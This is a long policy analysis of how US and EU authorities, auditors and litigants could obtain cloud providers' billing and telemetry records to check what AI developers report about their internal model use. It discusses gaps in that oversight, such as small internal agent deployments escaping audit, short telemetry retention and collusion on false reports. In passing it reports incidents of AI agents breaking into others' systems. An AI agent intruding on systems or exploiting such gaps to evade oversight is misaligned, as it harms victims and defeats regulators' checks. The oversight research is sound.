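The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has examined these ties more closely than any other official body. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents the FTC staff's findings, based on public sources and what the five companies provided up to September 2024. The staff anonymised or aggregated much of the confidential material, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a finding concerns.

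The staff found that the cloud providers held significant equity and certain rights to share revenue. In at least one partnership, the provider also received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

In return for the investment, developers had to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud. The staff called this "circular spending". It weakens the usual argument for trusting a bill, because a customer paying with its supplier's money may have less reason to dispute the charges.

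One provider's documents are mildly reassuring about its dependence on a developer. The provider judged that its commitment to the developer carried limited risk, because it could resell the equipment or use it internally if the developer ran out of money. That reasoning makes sense while demand for accelerators exceeds supply, but it is less reassuring for a company like Oracle, which would have to find new tenants for several gigawatts of capacity at once.

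The staff also found that providers received far more information than an ordinary cloud supplier would. To varying degrees, the partnerships gave them model specifications, development methods, performance and financial data, and customer usage and revenue figures. Some partnerships may also have let the companies place engineers inside each other's businesses. The staff were concerned about competition, because a provider could use what it learned to build rival products.

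A provider whose engineers worked with an unreleased model might know which version was running and what the developer used it for. Bills contain neither, so this access would help someone check what a developer says about its use of its own models. But providers got the access through partnerships with developers, so those that know the most about a developer are often the ones with the most money invested in it.

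### Collusion, and what invoices can prove

Heim and colleagues warn that providers and AI companies may have incentives to collude on false reporting. They expect oversight to be harder where a provider is part of an AI company or has close links to one. Collusion could be as simple as a provider agreeing to describe a cluster in the terms the developer prefers, or deciding not to look into a discrepancy that could embarrass a large customer.

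The strongest reason to trust a provider's invoices is that the provider prepares them before anyone has a reason to dispute them. It prepares its March bill to get paid, possibly months before a regulator asks about March. The amount then enters the provider's revenue, the developer's costs, and both companies' bank and tax records. To understate the bill later, the two firms would have to alter all of these records or give the regulator a figure that didn't match their accounts. Auditors check those accounts, and executives who sign false ones can face prosecution.

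This reply works well for the total amount a developer paid, but much less well for its internal use of compute. Counting internal work as serving customers would not change any total in the accounts, and the accounts do not include telemetry.

Small amounts of compute would also escape notice. By the earlier estimate, 30,000 agents might need up to 3,000 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, they would cost about $20 million a quarter. That is 0.02% of Microsoft's quarterly sales and less than 0.4% of Anthropic's compute costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A financial auditor could reasonably ignore an error of that size.

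Invoices for reserved capacity are weak evidence of use, because the customer pays even when the chips are idle. CNA reports that about 80% of the $518 billion in Anthropic commitments listed in the draft prospectus either cannot be cancelled or must be paid regardless of usage.

A listed developer's own accounts provide another check, because the developer has to report the cost of serving customers separately from research and development. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million more, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and internal use combined.

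Providers' bills can support the $8.95 billion total but not the way Anthropic divides it, and the company doesn't disclose its method. Auditors have reason to examine the division because it affects how profitable each sale appears. Anthropic might be tempted to class some of the cost of serving customers as research, which would make serving them look cheaper and non-customer use look larger than it was. Investor pressure would therefore favor overstating non-customer use, whereas a safety regulator might fear that it was understated. Auditing the division would not help separate internal agents from training, because both count as research.

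### What auditors have learned about outside evidence

Financial auditors have long had to decide how far to trust a company's own records and when to seek evidence from someone else. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Nobody has to apply these rules to a developer's statements about its use of AI, but they are a good guide to handling a cloud provider's records.

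Under AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, information from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than information from inside the company alone. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly also ranks above evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents rank above copies. A recent amendment covers electronic information that comes from an outside source but reaches the auditor through the company. A cloud bill that a developer exports from its own storage fits this description closely. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the auditor has to understand where such information came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company changed it or the controls over it.

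Under AS 2310, the auditing standard on confirmation, an auditor normally has to check cash and money owed by customers by asking the bank or customer directly, or by looking up the information at an outside source. The auditor must control the process, from choosing what to ask to receiving the reply, so that the company cannot intercept or alter the answer. The auditor must also consider anything they know about whether the person replying is objective. For an AI developer, that would include the cloud provider's equity stake in the developer.

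At the end of September 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion. Microsoft's auditor therefore has good reason to ask OpenAI to confirm the debt, and OpenAI's auditor could ask Microsoft what it had billed. A regulator could use the same procedure to ask each provider for the developer's accounts, the number and type of machines assigned to them, and the hours billed. It could also ask chip sellers and landlords to name any sites missing from the developer's list.

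Outside confirmation can fail, as it did with the German payments company Wirecard. Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion in trust accounts, most recently at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for years failed to ask a bank in Singapore directly about money supposedly held there, and had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. That month, the two Philippine banks said Wirecard was not their client and the documents bearing their names were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

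EY's evidence looked independent because it came from an outside trustee, but the trustee did not keep the bank's ledger. The banks that could have settled the matter had no record of the accounts. An auditor of AI use would make the same mistake by accepting a leasing company's letter about how many hours its chips ran, or a provider's report forwarded by the developer. The auditor has to send the request to the firm that metered the machines, at an address the auditor has found independently.

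## Access to the records under existing United States law

A cloud provider that receives such a request may not be free to answer it. Its contract with the developer will usually restrict what it can tell outsiders, and the federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what it can tell the government. The act makes the records hard to get for civil regulators, the officials most likely to doubt a developer's account of its internal use. Prosecutors can get them more easily, and in some ways private parties can get them more easily still.

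The law protects the "contents" of communications more strongly than non-content records. Contents include anything about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal guide *Privacy*. An engineer's prompt to a coding agent is contents. Chip-hours, machine assignments, power draw and traffic volumes are non-content records. The container logs that some providers keep could be either, depending on what the customer's program wrote in them.

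### When the developer agrees

The easiest way past both restrictions is the developer's consent. Section 2702 of the act, which FindLaw reproduces, allows a provider to release records "with the lawful consent of the customer or subscriber". Under section 2703, set out in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, public bodies with that consent may require the provider to hand over the records. A private auditor with the same consent still needs the provider's cooperation, because section 2702 permits disclosure but does not require it.

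A developer can waive a confidentiality clause that protects its own secrets, but not one that protects the provider's. Providers will probably object to disclosing prices. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the three companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Each of the three presumably wants to hide its own terms from the other two. Someone checking internal use needs records of machines and hours, not prices, so a request that leaves out prices should be easier to grant.

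A consent form that covers "billing records" leaves out telemetry, and one that names a single account leaves out the developer's other accounts. A careful auditor would ask for consent that covers every account held by the developer and its affiliates, and the provider's internal copies of the records as well as those it offers to customers. The developer should sign before the period under review begins, since some providers keep telemetry for only 30 days.

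Consent also has to come from the provider's customer, which may not be the developer. If Microsoft rented machines from a smaller cloud and ran OpenAI's work on them, Microsoft would be the smaller cloud's customer. Hindustan Times reports that when a business buys Claude as a managed service through its cloud account, the provider bills the business, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The business is therefore the provider's customer, and Anthropic can't consent on its behalf. An auditor who wanted to subtract this use from Anthropic's total would have to ask for a combined figure for many buyers.

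### Audit laws and embedded evaluators

Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 deal with outside audits. An audit law can give an auditor rights against the developer, its cloud providers, or both. If the auditor had rights only against the developer, it would get the developer's copies of the bills and logs, at whatever level of detail the developer had chosen. To give the auditor the provider's copies, the law would have to require the provider to answer the auditor or require the developer to sign a consent form.

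The Stored Communications Act itself should not stop a provider from giving non-content records to a private auditor, because it restricts their release only when the recipient is the government. A court might disagree if a regulator had hired the auditor to collect the records.

The evaluators that Anthropic has promised to embed are in a similar position. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will go ahead with them, whereas it treats the company's other proposals for pacing AI development as something the whole industry must do together. With access comparable to that of Anthropic's staff, the evaluators should be able to download an Amazon bill. They would not be able to see Amazon's internal telemetry, because Anthropic's staff can't see it either. Anthropic could fix this by naming the evaluators in a consent form and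 sending it to each provider.

### Whether the act covers rented accelerators

Without consent, the first legal issue is whether the provider offers a "remote computing service". The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines this as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. Renting out accelerators over a network seems to fit this definition. In *Viacom v. YouTube*, a 2008 copyright case, the court treated Google as such a provider with little discussion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cloud Computing*.

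Some lawyers have been less sure that the act covers cloud services. Bloomberg Law's *Uncertainty in the Cloud* (2012) cites a condition that the provider must hold the customer's data "solely" to store or process it. A free e-mail service that scans messages to choose advertisements may fail that condition, and some scholars conclude that such a service falls outside the act. But the condition appears in the provisions on contents, while the provisions on records apply to any provider of a remote computing service. A cloud provider that studied its customers' workloads for its own purposes would therefore probably still have to follow the provisions on records.

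The words "to the public" are hard to apply to a campus that a provider builds for one developer. If Oracle runs a site for OpenAI alone, nobody else can buy computing there. But Oracle sells computing to any business that can pay, and a customer large enough to fill a site is arguably still a member of the public. That reading seems the more natural one for Oracle or Amazon. It is weaker for SpaceX, which runs data centres for its own AI work and also rents capacity to Anthropic.

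If a campus is not a service to the public, section 2702 does not forbid the provider to give records to the government, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the provider can do so without any legal process. The provider might still be able to resist a demand, because section 2703 also covers any "electronic communication service", meaning one that lets its users send or receive electronic communications. EFF notes that this definition is not limited to public services. Courts have applied it to a company that ran e-mail for its own staff, but not to an airline merely because customers could send messages through its website. A provider that ran the network inside a campus could therefore claim to be covered. It would then be free to volunteer records to a regulator that had no power to compel them, a result odd enough that a court might try to avoid it.

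Some record-keepers are more clearly outside the act. A firm that leases chips to a developer supplies hardware, and a landlord supplies a building, so neither sells processing over a network. When Google runs Gemini for its own engineers, it is not serving a customer. A regulator could use its ordinary powers to demand records from any of these companies, but the records would be less detailed or less independent than a cloud provider's telemetry.

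### What a subpoena can obtain

A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony, which an agency can often issue without asking a judge. Under section 2703(c)(2), a government body can use an administrative, grand jury or trial subpoena to get a short list of facts about a customer. Congress wrote the list with telephone and internet accounts in mind, so applying it to accelerators takes some interpretation.

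| Item on the list | Likely equivalent for a developer | What it could help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, subscriber number | Company names and account numbers | Whether the developer left an account out |
| Length of service, start date, types of service | When each account opened, and whether it rents machines or buys a managed service | When a new supplier came into use |
| Session times and durations | Possibly the start and end of each machine's rental | Chip-hours, if a court accepts this reading |
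| Temporarily assigned network address | Internet addresses of the developer's machines | Whether traffic that a victim recorded came from the developer |
| Means and source of payment | The bank account that pays the bill | Who pays, though the list does not mention the amount |

The phrase "session times and durations" matters most for internal use. An investigator could argue that a session runs from when a customer launches a rented machine until the customer shuts it down. Multiplying the hours by the number of accelerators in each machine would then give chip-hours. But Congress put the phrase next to telephone connection records, which suggests that it meant people logging in and out. Even under the broader reading, a developer that launched its machines in January and left them running would have one long session for each machine.

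The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2013 that the government could use a subpoena to get non-content information in general. But the statute lists the specific records a subpoena can obtain, and the list does not include utilisation, power draw, network traffic or the number of machines.

### The court order for other records

To get those records without consent, a government body needs a warrant or a court order under section 2703(d). A judge may grant the order only if the applicant offers "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. This is easier to show than the probable cause that a warrant requires, but an agency running a purely civil investigation can't get the order.

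The restriction dates from 1994. Amendment notes in the U.S. Code show that before then, an administrative subpoena was enough to obtain any customer record, and a judge could grant an order if the records were relevant to "a legitimate law enforcement inquiry". Congress removed the subpoena option for most records and raised the standard for orders. Under the earlier rules, a civil regulator with subpoena power could probably have obtained a cloud provider's telemetry.

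The provider can ask the judge to narrow or cancel an order if the records are unusually voluminous or would be an undue burden to produce. Telemetry is open to this objection because one reading per second from each of 100,000 chips over 90 days comes to about 780 billion readings. An applicant would do better to ask for hourly averages from named clusters.

Providers have good reason to insist on the correct procedure. According to Bloomberg Law, a customer can sue over a knowing or intentional violation and recover damages and legal fees, but a provider is immune if it discloses records in response to valid legal process. A provider that gave records to a regulator informally would risk a lawsuit and gain nothing.

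Under the act's exception for urgent cases, a provider may give customer records to the government if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and disclosure can't wait. Another exception lets it release them where necessary to protect its own rights or property. The attack on Hugging Face probably would not have met the first exception, although an attack on a hospital could. The second might apply if a developer's agents broke into the provider's own systems.

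### Preserving records

A government body can also ask a provider to preserve records under section 2703(f), without a judge's approval. The provider must then keep the records it has for 90 days, and for another 90 if the body renews the request.

Suppose an official in California doubts a developer's summary for July to September and sends a request on 1 October to a provider that keeps telemetry for 30 days. The provider would have to hold the September readings until 30 December, or until 30 March if the official renews the request. It would already have deleted the readings for July and August.

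The duty to preserve data applies while the government seeks "a court order or other process". A civil regulator may have no process that can reach telemetry, so a provider could object that the duty does not apply. The regulator could answer that it was seeking the developer's consent or considering referring the matter to prosecutors. Since compliance costs little, most providers would probably keep the data.

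### Whether power readings belong to a customer

The act protects records "pertaining to a subscriber to or customer of" a service, but doesn't define "subscriber" or "customer". Gleicher (2009), in *Neither a Customer Nor a Subscriber Be*, finds that courts and dictionaries generally treat a customer as someone who buys goods or services. Gleicher worried that people who use free websites might have no protection. A developer that pays billions of dollars for computing is plainly a customer, but which of the provider's records pertain to the developer is less obvious.

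Nobody could work out one customer's power use from the main meter of a building that houses 200 customers. At a campus with a single tenant, the meter's total is close to that tenant's own use. If each accelerator and its share of the cooling and other equipment drew 1.5 kilowatts, for example, a steady 150 megawatts would mean that about 100,000 accelerators were running.

The act covers any "record or other information" that pertains to a customer, whatever the provider's reason for keeping it. That includes power readings that pertain to a customer, even though a regulator could argue that the provider collects them to manage its cooling and pay for its electricity, and would do so whoever the tenant was. A court would therefore probably protect power readings from a single-tenant site, where they would be most useful as evidence, but not from a shared building, where they would reveal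 little.

A regulator could instead ask the electricity company for a data center's hourly consumption, which would put an upper limit on the computing done there. The company sells power rather than computing, so the Stored Communications Act should not apply to its meter readings, although state privacy rules might.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI developers is a good test of these rules. On 30 September, Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) reported that the agency had opened the investigation earlier that year. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems or misused government websites. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), citing Reuters, describes the investigation as the first official US enforcement effort over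 AI agents that got out of control.

On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Demands to "third party AI organizations" were to follow. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days later. Infobae reported on 4 November that the FTC had taken no formal action against either company.

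The FTC's authority here covers unfair or deceptive conduct that harms consumers. A false statement about internal use, such as an advertisement claiming that a monitor checks everything the developer's agents do, could qualify if customers relied on it.

Suppose the FTC sent Microsoft a civil investigative demand for records of OpenAI's use of Azure. The demand would probably count as an administrative subpoena, so Microsoft would have to supply the listed facts, such as account names, start dates and network addresses. Section 2702 would bar Microsoft from disclosing utilisation or traffic data unless OpenAI agreed or an exception applied. The FTC could not get a court order for that data, because its investigation is civil.

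The FTC might have less access to records after it sues. In *FTC v. Netscape* (2000), it subpoenaed a provider for subscriber information during a civil lawsuit. According to EFF's summary, the federal court in California held that this subpoena was not a "trial subpoena" of the kind the Stored Communications Act allows. Other courts need not follow the decision, but it suggests that the FTC should collect basic account information before it files a case.

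METR's records are easier to obtain than a cloud provider's. METR doesn't sell computing to the public, so the Stored Communications Act is unlikely to protect the material it holds about OpenAI's agents. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and is part of the FTC's inquiry, and its material may be more revealing than Azure's telemetry. According to Infobae, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has said that reviews of logs showed AI systems following the instructions they received rather than acting on their own, a claim that chip-hours and power readings could not have supported or refuted.

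The FTC can also study an industry without accusing anyone. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business and their "relation to other corporations". National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* explains that recipients can ask the agency to limit or cancel an order, and that the agency can sue those that don't comply. In October 2026 the FTC used this power to ask nine large companies about personalised pricing. Its 2024 orders about AI partnerships used the same power to make cloud providers answer questions about their dealings with AI developers.

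Section 2703 lists the only ways a government body may compel customer records, so an order for one developer's telemetry would face the same obstacle as a civil investigative demand. The FTC could instead ask for combined figures, such as the total chip-hours that a provider's ten largest AI customers used in a quarter. Such a total arguably pertains to no particular customer, but for the same reason it could not be used to check what any one developer says about its use of its own models.

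### State attorneys general

State officials face the same limits, because the act's definition of a governmental entity includes state departments and agencies. This matters most in California, where the Attorney General can seek only civil penalties for false statements under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. If the Attorney General suspected that a developer had understated the risk from its internal use of its models, they could use an investigative subpoena to Amazon to confirm which accounts the developer held, but not to obtain the telemetry from those accounts.

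A state that opened a criminal investigation could get a court order if its own law allowed such orders. It would need facts that pointed to a crime, and reporting a wrong figure in a quarterly summary may not be one.

Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The *Netscape* decision would probably be an obstacle if they subpoenaed a cloud provider for OpenAI's records in that case. If a group of parents brought a private suit over the same conduct, the act would not stop the provider from giving the parents non-content records.

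### Prosecutors and Congress

A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges and can demand evidence. With a subpoena, it can obtain only the short list of subscriber facts. But a grand jury inquiry is a criminal investigation, so the prosecutor running it can ask a judge for an order covering telemetry and machine records. With a warrant, the prosecutor can also get contents, although the provider may have nothing readable to hand over if the developer holds its own encryption keys.

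Prosecutors may have difficulty showing that the records are connected with a crime. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim's logs would contain addresses and times, and prosecutors could use these to explain why they needed the matching machine assignments and traffic records. A developer that lied to a federal agency or to investors might also have committed a crime. A general suspicion that a company runs more agents than it admits would not be enough. The government doesn't have to tell the customer that it has obtained the records, so a developer might not know about the inquiry while it is under way.

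The act is less clear about congressional committees. It defines a governmental entity as a "department or agency" of the United States or of a state, and Congress is not normally called either. If a committee falls outside the definition, the limits in section 2703 don't apply to its subpoenas, and it could demand telemetry that the FTC can't. A provider could reply that Congress wrote the act to keep customers' records from the government, which ordinarily includes the legislature. Providers would therefore have reason to ask a court before answering a subpoena. A committee that needs answers quickly would probably do better to question the developer's executives in public.

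### Private plaintiffs

Section 2702(c)(6) of the Stored Communications Act allows a provider to give non-content records to "any person other than a governmental entity". A company that sues a developer can therefore subpoena the provider for usage records, and the provider cannot use the act as a defence. In *Viacom v. YouTube*, the court denied Viacom access to private videos but allowed it data on how often people had watched each one. Viacom was suing the company that held the data, whereas a plaintiff suing an AI developer would have to subpoena its cloud provider, but the act does not distinguish between these situations.

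In theory, a private litigant can get usage telemetry more easily than the FTC or a state attorney general can. This is partly because Congress wrote the act to protect people from the government, and when it tightened the rules in 1994, it left the provision on private parties unchanged.

The advantage is smaller in practice. A regulator can start asking questions on the basis of a suspicion, but a plaintiff needs a lawsuit that survives the developer's early motions to dismiss. The records must also be relevant to the claim. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, it could probably justify requesting traffic and machine assignments from the days of the attack, but not a year of OpenAI's total inference. Shareholders who claimed that Anthropic had misled them about its internal use would have a better argument for company-wide figures. But in a federal securities case, they would normally have to wait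 for those figures until the judge had refused to dismiss the case, and by then the telemetry might no longer exist.

Judges also restrict what plaintiffs may do with confidential records. Section 2702's ban on giving customer records to the government applies to providers, so it doesn't prevent a plaintiff from passing them on to a regulator, but the judge's confidentiality order probably would.

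Another limit is who could sue over internal use. Only the Attorney General can enforce California's act, and most people have no contract with a developer that promises anything about how its own engineers use its models. Private litigation may expose a developer's internal use after something has gone wrong, but it is a poor way to check routine figures.

### Making the developer produce or consent

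A regulator that can't get records from the provider can demand them from the developer. The Stored Communications Act does not protect a customer from a request for its own documents. The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle cover cloud bills, reservation reports and activity logs, along with request logs and internal messages that no cloud provider has. Those request logs and messages are better evidence for claims about purpose and safeguards than anything the provider could supply.

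Records obtained through the developer could be altered or incomplete. The regulator could make alteration harder by requiring the developer to download fresh copies while an official watched. The official would still see only what the provider offers its customers, and could not tell whether the developer had left out an account. To check for missing accounts, the regulator could subpoena each major provider for basic subscriber information on every account in the developer's name. This would show whether the developer had produced records for all of those accounts.

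The other option is to press the developer for consent, which would also allow the regulator to demand the provider's internal telemetry. It is doubtful that an agency could force a developer to consent. EFF cites a 2008 decision from Mississippi, *J.T. Shannon Lumber v. Gilco Lumber*, which found nothing in the act permitting "coercion of defendants" to allow disclosure. That case was about contents, so a court might be more willing to order consent for bills and machine-hours.

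An agency can often get a developer's consent without an order, by making it part of a settlement or by offering to drop a broader demand in exchange. OpenAI has said it will work constructively with the FTC, according to Infobae, and signing a consent form addressed to Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon would be a small burden compared with answering 50 pages of questions. A refusal would give the regulator a reason to look more closely at the developer's own logs, though it would not prove that the developer had something to hide, since the developer may fear leaks to competitors.

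| Requester | Instrument | Records reachable from a cloud provider | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor or embedded evaluator | The developer's written consent | Any non-content record the consent covers | The developer may refuse, and the provider may protect its own secrets |
| FTC | Civil investigative demand or section 6(b) order | Subscriber facts, or more with the developer's consent | Telemetry requires a criminal investigation |
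| State attorney general | Investigative subpoena | Subscriber facts, or more with the developer's consent | The same, and subpoenas may reach less once a lawsuit begins |
| Grand jury or prosecutor | Subpoena, court order or warrant | Subscriber facts by subpoena, other records by court order, contents by warrant | Specific facts must connect the records to a crime |
| Congressional committee | Committee subpoena | Possibly all non-content records | Unclear whether the act's limits apply to Congress |
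| Civil plaintiff | Subpoena in a lawsuit | Non-content records relevant to the claim | Needs a viable case, and the telemetry may expire first |
| Any government body | Preservation request | None, but the provider must keep what it has for 90 days, renewable once | Cannot recover what the provider has already deleted |

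## Access in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, gives regulators no power to demand a developer's compute records from its cloud provider. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which let it question only the company that makes the model. European and British criminal investigators can seek records directly from the cloud provider, but only if they suspect a crime.

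The act's term "provider" can mislead here, because it means the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, not the firm that rents machines to the developer.

### Whom the Commission can ask

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation a developer must keep and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that documentation covers computing resources and energy consumption. The Commission could therefore ask a developer for its cloud bills and reservation reports, if they are relevant to one of the developer's duties.

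The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the fine can apply to incorrect or incomplete replies. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

Some cloud companies also make models, so the Commission can request information from them too. But the information has to concern the recipient's own compliance, so the Commission could not use a request to Google about Gemini to find out how many chips Anthropic rents from Google.

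If a developer's replies to information requests are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act also lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the access that the Commission may demand from the developer for an evaluation. This can include "internal access", access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

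This might let officials log in to the developer's cloud account and download a fresh bill, rather than rely on a file the developer had stored. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the developer could object that evaluating a model doesn't require a bill. Like the evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed, officials would still not see the cloud provider's internal telemetry.

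The regulation also mentions documents that other people supply voluntarily. A cloud provider could send the Commission its records if its contract with the developer allows, but the regulation does not require it to. If the Commission opened proceedings to fine the developer, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally inspect those records.

### Inspections

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI *systems*, which are products built around a model. The powers cover systems made by the same company or group as the model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, officials can enter an operator's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can also order an operator to retain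 data, which would help preserve short-lived telemetry.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives the act's definition of an operator, which covers a system's provider, manufacturer, deployer (the organisation using it), authorised representative, importer and distributor. A firm that only rents out machines is none of these. Inspectors could visit a European developer that runs its own data centre, but they would have no similar right to enter a data centre where the developer was a tenant.

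A cloud provider that resells a developer's AI system in the EU might count as a distributor. Even then, inspectors would be there to check the system on sale, so they would struggle to justify copying records of the developer's internal work.

### Models that stay inside the developer

The Commission has powers over a model only if the model is on the EU market. According to its FAQ, a model is on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model used to screen job applicants in Dublin would probably qualify.

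An unreleased model that writes code for its successor is a harder case. If a developer relies on AI for most of its code, the model is arguably essential, because the developer could not provide its products without it. But the act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and building the next model fits that description well. The argument for exclusion seems stronger as long as the model is used for nothing else. The Commission's reading isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

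Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the act covers a developer's internal use of its own models. He also examines arguments that the act might apply to AI systems, rather than models, because a developer puts a system into service for its own use, a company located in the EU uses the system, or someone uses the system's output there. None of these arguments depends on where the chips are, so renting a data centre in Sweden would not by itself bring a developer's internal use under the act.

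Once a model is on the market, the Commission can ask about it more easily, and the developer arguably has to assess the risks from staff using it. The doubt is mainly about the period before release, which can be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

The AI Office should at least know that such a model exists. A developer that plans to market a model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its training has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the code's signatories. These companies would find it awkward to argue that the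 AI Office has no legitimate interest in their internal use of models for research.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests went to developers of general-purpose models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not name the recipients but confirmed they included some developers of the "most advanced" models.

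The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after public release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission had contacted Chinese companies, among others, and was still reviewing the replies. None of these accounts mentions a question about internal use or computing power, or a request to a cloud provider about a customer.

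Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company may decline a "simple request", but Article 91 requires a model's developer to supply what the Commission asks for. According to Euractiv, the Commission would in practice send a second request before fining a company for not answering.

### Laws that let the Commission question anyone

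The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms, already contained a broader power. Article 67 allows the Commission to demand information from the platform under investigation and from "any other natural or legal person" who, in the course of business, may reasonably know something about the suspected infringement. That could include the platform's cloud provider. The Commission can fine a recipient up to 1% of its annual turnover for a false answer.

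The Commission can request information from cloud providers under the Digital Services Act when it suspects a designated service of breaching that Act. It cannot use this power to enforce the AI Act. Designated services generally have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If the Commission suspected one of misreporting its chatbot's risks, it could ask a cloud provider how heavily the public used the chatbot. Records of the developer's own coding agents would probably be irrelevant to that investigation.

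Under EU competition law, the European Commission can require information from any company in an antitrust case, not only from the suspects. If it investigated a partnership between a cloud provider and a developer, it could therefore collect detailed compute records. But it may use that information only for the purpose for which it was requested.

### Criminal cases under the e-Evidence Regulation

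Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order a service provider in another to hand over electronic evidence in a criminal case. The e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023, lets them send a European Production Order directly to the provider's establishment or legal representative, wherever the provider stores the data. The provider normally has 10 days to reply, or eight hours in an emergency.

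The regulation covers online services that store or otherwise process data for their users, as long as storage is a "defining component" of the service. An ordinary cloud account is covered because the customer keeps its data and model weights there. A contract for bare accelerators, with the developer's files stored elsewhere, is less clearly covered, because the provider could argue that it sells computation and that any storage is incidental. Courts have had little time to consider the point, but most developers' accounts are probably covered because the large clouds sell storage and computing together.

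The regulation sorts data into four categories. The table's second column is an interpretation, because the drafters did not have accelerators in mind.

| Category | Cloud records that probably belong in it | Which offences | Who must issue or approve the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber data | Account names, payment details, type and duration of service, perhaps invoices | Any | A judge or prosecutor |
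| Data requested only to identify a user | The customer behind an internet address at a given time | Any | A judge or prosecutor |
| Traffic data | Start and stop times of machines, volumes of network traffic, probably chip utilisation | Those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and some listed crimes such as attacks on computer systems | A judge |
| Content data | Prompts, outputs, code and model weights | The same as for traffic data | A judge |

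Invoices are the most useful of the records that are hard to classify. The definition of subscriber data lists "billing and payment data" among the details that identify a customer. If that includes itemised invoices, a prosecutor could obtain a customer's chip-hours when investigating any crime. If it includes only the payment method and billing address, chip-hours would be traffic data, and the prosecutor could obtain them only with a judge's approval and for a more serious offence.

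Telemetry is less likely to fall outside the regulation, because content data means any digital data that is neither subscriber data nor traffic data. A court that refused to treat power readings as traffic data would therefore have to treat them as content data, and the conditions for obtaining them would be nearly the same.

An authority can also send a European Preservation Order, which bars the provider from deleting data for 60 days, extendable by 30 days.

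The e-Evidence Regulation doesn't help the AI Office when it doubts a developer's figures, because breaches of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models lead to administrative fines, not prison. The e-Evidence Regulation becomes useful if a developer's agents break into someone's computers, or if prosecutors suspect the developer of fraud.

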